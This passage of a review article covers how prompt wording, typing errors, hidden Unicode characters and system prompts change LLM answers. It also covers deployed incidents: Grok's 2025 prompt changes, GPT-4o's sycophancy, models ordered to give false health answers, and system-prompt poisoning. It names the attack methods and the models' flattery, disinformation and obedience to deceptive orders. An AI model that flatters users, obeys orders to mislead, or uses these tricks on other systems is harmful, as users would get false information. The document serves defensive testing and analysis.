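Part of the variation probably comes from the scoring. For the open models, Su and colleagues compared the probabilities of the options instead of reading written answers, and Hua and colleagues found that this method can greatly exaggerate sensitivity to wording. Scores in Su and colleagues' set-up were also generally low. Llama-3.1-8B reached 52% with its best separator, compared with 68.4% in the baseline of Hu and colleagues. GPT-4o wrote its answers, and a custom program extracted the chosen letter from the text. Because GPT-4o is a strong model, its score of 33% may well mean that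 the program missed many correct answers.

If every model gets the same separator, Su and colleagues' full results don't support their statement that changing it can put any model in the lead. Among the three smaller models, Qwen comes first on MMLU with 25 separators and Gemma with 5. Llama-3.1-8B never comes first on MMLU or the other two main benchmarks, and it can lead only if its rivals get worse separators than it does. But the ranking of Qwen and Gemma does depend on the separator, which is reason enough to distrust a leaderboard on which they are a few points apart.

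To find out why separators matter, Su and colleagues used a simpler task, in which Llama-3.1-8B looks up a word in a list and returns the matching entry. Its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. They also found that the score for the word being looked up, relative to the other words in the list, was 25% higher with a line break than with a space. They describe this as the separator steering the model's attention.

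The method measures attention indirectly, by removing parts of the input and recording how much the output changes. Removing the word needed for a lookup task naturally changes the output more when the model solves the task than when it fails. The higher score could therefore be another sign that the model succeeds more often with line breaks, rather than an explanation of why it does.

Telling the model which separator to expect raised average accuracy. Su and colleagues added a line, apparently in the system prompt, that introduced the multiple-choice questions and named the separator. On MMLU, average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for both Llama models and by 14.2 points for Qwen. The paper's summary table puts the last two gains in the wrong columns. On CommonsenseQA, the Llama models gained 26 and 28 points.

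The CommonsenseQA gains may have little to do with the separator. According to the instructions for repeating the experiment, the MMLU prompts already had an introductory line, while the CommonsenseQA prompts had none. On CommonsenseQA, the line naming the separator was therefore also the first to tell the model that it was looking at multiple-choice questions with answers. A fair control would add the same line without naming the separator.

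Naming the separator also didn't make the Llama models much less sensitive to it. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst separators went from 18.3 to 17.5 points for the 8B model and from 16.1 to 16.5 for the 70B model. For Qwen it shrank from 25.0 to 15.7. Su and colleagues recommend line breaks or exclamation marks, but they chose these on the same benchmarks they used to measure the benefit. The line break is the safer choice because it is already the usual format.

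A result in an appendix limits Su and colleagues' claim that sensitivity to separators is pervasive. They trained Llama-3.2-3B further on chat data, once with ordinary formatting and once with random separators, and concluded that the random separators didn't help. But after the ordinary training, the model's MMLU accuracy was between 57.0% and 58.1% with each of the 30 separators, so there was almost no sensitivity for the random separators to reduce. Su and colleagues do not report how the model behaved before the training, so either the training removed the sensitivity or the model never had it.

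### Edits to the instruction

*Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) searched for harmful edits to instructions for three tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a text answers a question, and whether a film review is positive. Half of the instructions contained a role, such as "As a sentiment classifier". The published results don't separate instructions with a role from those without one, so they can't show whether a typing error in the role itself matters.

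A greedy search edited either characters ("Evaluane the sentiment of the given text and clahsify it") or whole words. It left the names of the possible answers and common words like "the" unchanged. Character edits reduced the number of correct answers from the two models, Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large, by 7.7% on average, or about 6 percentage points of accuracy. Word replacements reduced it by 17.4%.

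Character edits preserve the meaning of instructions better than word replacements do. Agrawal and colleagues measured this with a separate model that scores how similar two texts are. Word replacement can produce nonsense that a person would also struggle to follow. In one example they took from earlier work, "the given pair of sentences" had become "the made coupling of condemns", apparently because the program used the legal sense of "sentences".

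Agrawal and colleagues do not state whether they tested the edits on different questions from those they used to find them. If they used the same questions, part of the loss is due to chance, but probably not most of it. With the 6.6% churn from the date study, the worst of 100 harmless edits would appear to lower the score by about two points on 1,000 questions, compared with the six points lost to character edits.

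Gan and colleagues found almost no effect when they tried character edits on instructions from an earlier collection. Accuracy fell by about 0.1 points on average on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The difference between tasks may explain this, because an MMLU question with four options makes sense without an instruction, whereas a film review alone doesn't show what the model should do with it.

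Agrawal and colleagues then compared several defences. The table shows the share of correct answers lost with each one.

| Defence | Character edits | Word replacements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| The model repairs the instruction once | 1.6% | 13.0% |
| The model repeats the repair, up to five times | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| A model trained to repair text does the same | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| The model answers with five repaired versions and takes a majority vote | 3.7% | 13.0% |
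| Training makes activations for damaged and clean instructions similar | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| A program replaces words to make the text more predictable | 11.0% | 18.2% |

Asking the model to repair the instruction recovered about four-fifths of the performance lost to character edits. Every defence kept average accuracy on undamaged instructions within about one point of the original. Making the text more predictable hurt performance, probably because the most predictable word often isn't the one the author wrote.

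Self-repair worked well on instructions but poorly on questions with random typing errors. Instructions are easier to repair because they are short, mostly use standard phrases, and contain no numbers that a typing error could change beyond recovery. The two trained defences had learned from other datasets, so this was a fair test of whether they generalise. But Agrawal and colleagues do not describe a search for edits that defeat the defended models. An attacker who knew about the repair step could look for an edit that survives it.

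Mu and colleagues tested a defence that uses one prompt to have the model restore a damaged question and a second to guide its answer. GPT-4o wrote both prompts after seeing examples. It also damaged the questions, under instructions to keep them understandable, so the edits were not found by searching for ones that cause errors. Letter errors lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic problems from 84.3% to 77.5%, and the defence raised it to 82.2%.

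Restoring the question accounted for nearly all of the benefit on GSM8K. Accuracy was 69.1% with no defence, 73.8% with that step alone, and 73.9% with both steps. A dictionary-based spell-checker did worse than the full method on all three benchmarks where Mu and colleagues compared them, and on one it lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 86.4%.

The test favoured the defence, because the same model produced the errors and wrote the prompts for undoing them. When the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the prompts, the benefit on GSM8K disappeared, although a large gain on CommonsenseQA remained. The defence also uses roughly two to three times as many tokens as a plain question. Newer models need it less. Without any defence, letter errors reduced the number of correct answers on 254 algebra questions by one for GPT-4o, two for o3-mini and seven for o1-mini.

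### Hidden characters in code

Some edits leave text looking the same on the screen while changing what the model receives. Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, tested four of them on 300 short JavaScript programs:

- Reordering stores part of the code backwards and adds a control character that makes the screen show it the right way round.
- Invisible characters go between the visible ones.
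- Deletions put an extra letter and a backspace before each character, so that the letter disappears from view.
- Lookalikes replace letters with symbols that have the same shape.

A fixed rule altered the code from the beginning onwards, in steps from 20% to 100% of the characters (for lookalikes, of the characters that have one). These edits are not small, since even the lightest setting for the first three changes about 100 characters in a 500-character program. No one selected the edits by their results, so there was no need for a fresh test.

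The models had to decide whether the code matched a description, and the correct answer was always yes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. All three models scored 100% on the unaltered code.

| Model | Code altered | Reordering | Invisible characters | Deletions | Lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 20% | 72.7 | 65.7 | 60.3 | 86.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 100% | 16.3 | 47.7 | 15.3 | 67.7 |
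| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 20% | 46.3 | 66.3 | 34.7 | 84.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 100% | 22.0 | 56.7 | 11.3 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 2.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

GPT-4o, the newest model, did by far the worst, answering "No" almost every time regardless of how much of the code had changed. Wen and colleagues suggest that it detects the special characters and rejects the code as a precaution. That is possible, but the experiment allowed only "Yes" or "No" answers. Asking the model for a reason would have been a simple check.

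"No" may even be the correct answer. The edits preserve the meaning for someone looking at the screen, but a computer runs the stored characters. If one letter of a JavaScript command is replaced with a lookalike, the command no longer works, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the altered code would not compile. A careful reviewer who could see the hidden characters might also answer that such code doesn't match its description.

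The perfect scores on clean code are also weak evidence of understanding, because a model that answers yes to everything would score 100%. Including programs that don't match their descriptions would have shown whether the models could tell the difference, and whether hidden characters can also make a model approve code it should reject.

Wen and colleagues recommend cleaning the text before the model reads it, but did not test this. In principle it should work better than correcting typing errors, since it involves little guessing. But the cleaning has to match the trick, since removing only the backspaces, for example, would leave all the extra letters in the code. Removing every invisible character would also damage some legitimate text, since Persian spelling uses the one that Wen and colleagues inserted.

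## What happens in deployed systems and what it means for security

The role experiments put a sentence or a short description before a test question. But companies that sell chatbots use system prompts of several thousand words and rewrite parts of them with each release. Several people can change these prompts, and a change reaches every user.

### What real system prompts contain

Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, analysed 407 system prompts from 62 vendors. The prompts came from four public collections, whose contributors had mostly extracted them from products or reconstructed them. Only 31 were official texts, all published by Anthropic. Some files were near-copies, so the dataset contains about 370 different prompts.

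A program assigned each paragraph to one category according to the words in it.

| Content | Share of words |
|---|---|
| Tools and procedures | 58.0% |
| Formatting and style | 12.4% |
| Memory and context | 7.4% |
| Safety policy | 5.4% |
| Identity or persona | 2.9% |
| Legal matters | 2.1% |
| Protection against instructions hidden in other text | 0.2% |
| Other | 11.7% |

Prompts for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words. If the overall share of 2.9% applies to them, about 160 of those words describe who the model is. These percentages are rough because, in a check of 48 paragraphs, the program had put only 35 in the right category.

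Roles take up much more of the text in the 1,309 prompts that *Who Controls the Conversation?* covers. Of these, 1,107 belong to custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a single purpose, such as teaching German to beginners. More than 40% of the passages in these single-purpose prompts deal with the model's role and identity, compared with more than 25% in prompts for general products.

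The two studies counted differently, which probably explains much of the gap. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, a passage was usually one sentence and could match several topics. Patsakis and colleagues gave each paragraph a single category, so a role mentioned in a paragraph about tools counted as tools. Custom GPT prompts are also much shorter, averaging 2,841 characters, or roughly 500 words.

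The prompts in the role experiments are therefore more like those of a custom GPT than those of a large commercial product. The experiments tested one-sentence roles, whereas in a commercial prompt "You are a helpful assistant" is one sentence among hundreds. The sentence could have less effect there, because so much other text also influences the answer, but that would need to be tested.

Few of the instructions in the collection tell the model what to do when it doesn't know the answer. Patsakis and colleagues found about 2,500 lines on refusing or being unable to do something, and their program linked only 20 of them to uncertainty. It could not classify most of the others, so the true number may be higher. Of the 407 prompts, 286 ask for both brevity and thoroughness. A prompt can do this without contradicting itself, for example by asking for short greetings and thorough reports. But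 instructions to be brief made some models invent more facts in Giskard's tests, so a developer should check which of the two instructions the model follows on a difficult question.

### How prompts change, and what leaked ones cannot prove

Nobody outside the companies can confirm that a leaked prompt is complete, correctly dated or identical to what the model received. Of the 407 files, 341 have no near-copy in another collection to check them against.

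Patsakis and colleagues could compare leaked prompts with the ones Anthropic had published for five Claude models. On average, the leaked file contained 76% of the official text's five-word sequences, which suggests that leaks are often fairly faithful. However, the leaked prompts averaged 20,215 words and the official ones 3,080. Most of the additional words described tools, so safety policy made up 8.9% of the leaked text, compared with 34.5% of the official text. Someone who tests a Claude model with only the published prompt may therefore be testing something quite different from the product.

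Anthropic's dated official prompts are the best evidence of how prompts change. Between releases, Anthropic added or removed an average of 1,319 words in its Sonnet prompts and 1,424 in its Opus prompts. A replaced word counts twice, once as removed and once as added, so this is like replacing about 700 words in a text of 3,000.

The growth figures are harder to interpret. Patsakis and colleagues report an average net change of 585 words per release for Opus. Over the eight changes in that series, that would total 4,680 words, but the longest official Opus prompt in their comparison has 3,678, so the average probably ignores whether a prompt grew or shrank. Leaked Claude prompts changed by about 15,000 words per release, over ten times as much as the official ones, which they sensibly attribute to unstable records rather than real revisions.

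Prompts can also become outdated when nobody edits them. One leaked prompt for an Anthropic product has 34,900 words and names 15 models. If one of those models is withdrawn or renamed, the prompt will contain a false statement until someone corrects it.

None of this shows how the products behave. Patsakis and colleagues studied only the text of the prompts and leave open whether differences between prompts change the answers. The evidence on that question includes a few incidents that companies blamed on their own instructions to the model.

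### Grok in May and July 2025

In May 2025, the version of xAI's chatbot Grok that replies to posts on the social network X kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on 14 May, and that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the edit bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. In February, xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change after Grok briefly censored certain sources.

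An added instruction is a plausible explanation, because random variation would be unlikely to make a chatbot return to the same topic in unrelated conversations. But the account comes from xAI, which had an interest in blaming a single edit. The account also doesn't explain every bad answer from that time. Grok questioned the historical consensus on how many people were killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

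In July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI blamed its own software update in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, saying that the update had added outdated instructions to Grok's input on the night of 7 July. The update was live for 16 hours. *Who Controls the Conversation?* attributes the July episode to "unauthorized changes", but that was xAI's explanation for the May incident.

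xAI then looked for the lines responsible by running what it called "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes one part of a system to see whether the problem disappears. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines that xAI identified. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The last asked for an engaging reply, just like a human's, that didn't repeat what the post already contained.

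A reviewer might well have approved the last two lines, which look like ordinary advice on style. But according to xAI's explanation, as reported by The Decoder, a chatbot on X that reflects the tone of a post will also reflect the tone of an extremist post. The system prompt determined how much strangers' posts influenced the answers. The same lines might have done little harm in a chatbot that only helps people with their code.

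Removing lines one at a time is much better than comparing Grok before and after the incident, because xAI changed several things within days. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the weekend of 4 July, before the faulty update, adding that the chatbot should not shy away from politically incorrect claims. The excerpts in *Who Controls the Conversation?* show that xAI deleted this line on 9 July, added a similar one on 12 July and made further changes on 15 July. But xAI's statement includes no numbers, such as how often Grok produced extremist replies with and without each line, so outsiders can't judge how well the experiments support its conclusion.

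xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as Wccftech quotes it. The update may have been separate from the model, but the content of the replies could not have been. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so the model had to supply that material from its training or from the posts it read. Czopek thinks that both probably played a part. Giving the same three lines and the same posts to another company's model would show how much depended on Grok itself.

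### GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI changed the system prompt "to mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", and then went back to the previous version of the model.

The case shows why companies use system prompts this way. They can edit the text immediately for all users, whereas training a new model takes much longer. The case doesn't show how well the new instructions worked, because OpenAI said they removed "much" of the harm but gave no figure, and it soon replaced the faulty model with the old one. If a company changes the prompt and the model within days of each other, users can't tell which change caused the difference they notice.

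### Chatbots instructed to give false health answers

Developers can also deliberately use a system prompt to make a chatbot unreliable. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) gave five models system instructions to answer health questions incorrectly in a formal, convincing and scientific tone. The instructions also asked for invented references to reputable sources (University of South Australia, 2025). The researchers asked each model ten questions twice.

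GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2-90B Vision and Grok Beta gave false answers all 20 times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8 of 20 times. In total, 88 of 100 answers were false, including claims that HIV is airborne, that garlic can replace antibiotics and that 5G causes infertility.

The 88% figure measures how often the models obeyed orders to give false health advice, not how often chatbots normally give it. The model in the 2023 ChatGPT study only partly obeyed a similar order, but four of these newer models obeyed every time. The newer models may follow system messages more closely, as OpenAI had promised its future models would, but the questions and orders were also different.

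The difference between Claude and the others is probably real, though the sample is smaller than it looks because each question appears twice. If a model's two answers to a question always agreed, the comparison would be 10 out of 10 answers false against 4 out of 10. A gap that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

The researchers also built a health disinformation chatbot in OpenAI's GPT Store, where users share custom GPTs. According to the University of South Australia, the team found public tools there already giving false health information. Someone who can't program can therefore still write a system prompt that misleads strangers.

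Some of the same researchers later tested six chatbots as the public uses them. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) sent each chatbot 90 requests for health disinformation between 27 and 30 November 2025. Thirty requests were direct, 30 used a character and 30 used a fictional setting. The table shows how many requests of each type produced disinformation.

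| Chatbot and model | Direct request | With a character | As fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 |

Gemini refused every direct request and complied with every indirect request that used a character. This effect is far larger than the effect of roles on accuracy in the benchmark experiments, although the indirect requests changed more than the role. The harmful requests here came from the user, so the results don't show whether ChatGPT or Claude would still obey a developer who ordered them to lie.

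Comparison with an earlier test suggests that refusals depend on the product built around a model as well as on the model itself. In 2023, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both ran on GPT-4, but Copilot refused all direct requests for disinformation and ChatGPT did not. By November 2025, when the two products ran on closely related OpenAI models, the results had reversed. The difference could come from system prompts, filters that check the output, or different versions of the model. Outside testers can't tell which of these is responsible, and their results may no longer hold after the next update.

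### Who can change what

Five kinds of people can alter what a model receives, and they differ in what they gain and whom they affect.

| Who | What they can change | What they can gain | Who is affected | How someone might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The model, its default instructions and the software that assembles the input | Control over how the product behaves | Everyone who uses the product, and often applications built on the model | Public complaints, published prompts, repeated outside tests |
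| Developer | The application's system prompt | Control over the application's answers, including the power to deceive | All users of the application | Tests of the application, or the provider's checks on output |
| Attacker with access to the system prompt | The same text as the developer | The same control, without the developer's knowledge | All users of the application | Comparison with the approved text, or a sudden fall in test scores |
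| User | The question | Usually nothing from a wrong answer | Mainly the user | The user rereads the question or asks again |
| Third party | Web pages, documents, posts or code that the model reads | A wrong decision by someone else's system | Anyone whose system reads the text | Checks on sources and searches for hidden characters |

An attacker who can edit the system prompt can do much more damage than one who can edit a question. In *System Prompt Poisoning*, Guo and Cai (2025) found that one system prompt edit lowered accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 93.2% to 0.8%. The effect persisted over 500 turns of conversation, whereas ordinary role instructions tend to fade.

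That fall is evidence about sabotage, not about the effects of a clumsy role or a misspelled instruction. A fall this large would also be easy to detect with a few test questions. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden could make the model wrong only on a chosen topic, which would hardly change its average score on a general benchmark.

An attacker can sometimes change a product's prompt without breaking into its system, because developers copy prompts from each other. Patsakis and colleagues found that half of the five-word sequences in the prompt for Tencent's CodeBuddy also appear in the prompt for Cline, another coding assistant. A harmful line inserted into a widely copied prompt could reach several products whose developers had never dealt with the attacker.

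In contrast, a user's typing error mainly affects that user's answer. Suppose an application answers 10,000 questions a day. If one error lowers the chance of a correct answer by three percentage points, as the results on GSM8K roughly suggest for a wrong key, it causes an average of 0.03 additional wrong answers. A change to the system prompt that had the same effect on every question would cause 300 a day. It could also be harder to notice, because each user sees only a few answers and has no reason to suspect the prompt.

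This also limits what the edits found by search in the ChatGPT study mean for security, because a user who tries ten spellings until ChatGPT gives a wrong answer misleads only themselves. Users who want the model to break its rules do have something to gain, since small edits can sometimes change whether a model refuses a request.

When a company relies on a model to sort job applications, check insurance claims or review code, the person who submits the text may want a particular decision. That person has a reason to search for an edit that produces it, and the company may never see the edit. In tests by Wen and colleagues, hidden characters made GPT-4o reject nearly all the code, but the tests don't show whether the same trick would get bad code approved.

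Third parties can also supply false content without editing any characters. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested whether three AI research systems would use a manipulated dataset. The systems retrieved it in 84% of runs and presented its false conclusion without any caveat in 50% of all runs. If the second group of runs falls entirely within the first, the systems repeated the false conclusion without a caveat in about 59% of the runs that retrieved the dataset.

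A more critical prompt appeared to help the systems resist manipulated data, but *Distributed Denial of Science* concludes that much of the apparent resistance came from not finding the data rather than from recognising that it was false. The systems retrieved the data in 91% of the runs with a minimal prompt and in 77% with a prompt labelled "Critical". A developer who looked only at the final answers might wrongly conclude that the prompt had made the system better at recognising false data. Some of the protection would have disappeared if the false data had been easier to find.

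### Testing what users actually receive

Developers should test the complete text that reaches the model, not only the file that contains their instructions. In July 2025 xAI's software added old instructions from elsewhere, so a test of the intended prompt would have missed them. Templates can also insert a default role or today's date. The simplest safeguard is to record the final text just before it goes to the model, together with the model's version and settings.

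Software can detect tampering by comparing the system prompt in use with a stored copy of the approved version and raising an alarm if anything has changed other than expected parts, such as the date. Guo and Cai propose such integrity checks. These checks would not catch a bad instruction that the developer approved, which can only be found by testing the model's answers.

Patsakis and colleagues recommend treating prompts like software, with numbered versions and tests that are rerun after every change. The smaller the fall in accuracy, the more questions a test needs to detect it. The table gives the approximate number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a fall at the usual 5% significance threshold, if the old and new prompts are tested on the same questions.

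| Fall in accuracy | Assumed churn | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 25% | about 50 |
| 5 points | 10% | about 310 |
| 2 points | 6.6% | about 1,300 |

A developer can therefore run 50 questions after every edit to catch a severe failure, and keep the long test for new releases. Fifty questions would usually miss an effect as small as that of most role instructions. Questions from the application's own users are better than a general benchmark, if someone has established the right answers. A new model version needs the same tests even if the prompt hasn't changed, because it may follow the instructions differently.

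The test should include both questions the model ought to answer and questions it ought to decline. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared 72 system prompts with no system prompt. The prompts had more effect on how readily models refused than on how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones. A developer who tests only harmful requests could therefore mistake a more cautious model for a safer one. Testing only unanswerable questions could lead to the same mistake.

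If the tests show a problem, removing one instruction at a time can help find the cause, as xAI did after the damage was done. Doing this before release would take little work for a short prompt. For a prompt of 20,000 words, it is more practical to remove whole sections first. Some problems need two instructions in combination, or an instruction and a certain kind of input, so the test questions should resemble what the application will receive. For a chatbot that replies to strangers' posts, this includes hostile posts.

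The same test should include questions with typing errors. A developer can take these errors from real messages, or add errors at a similar rate while leaving numbers unchanged, and use correctly spelled rewordings as the control. If the application reads documents from other people, the test should also include documents with hidden characters and false statements, because spell-checking users' questions does not address either.
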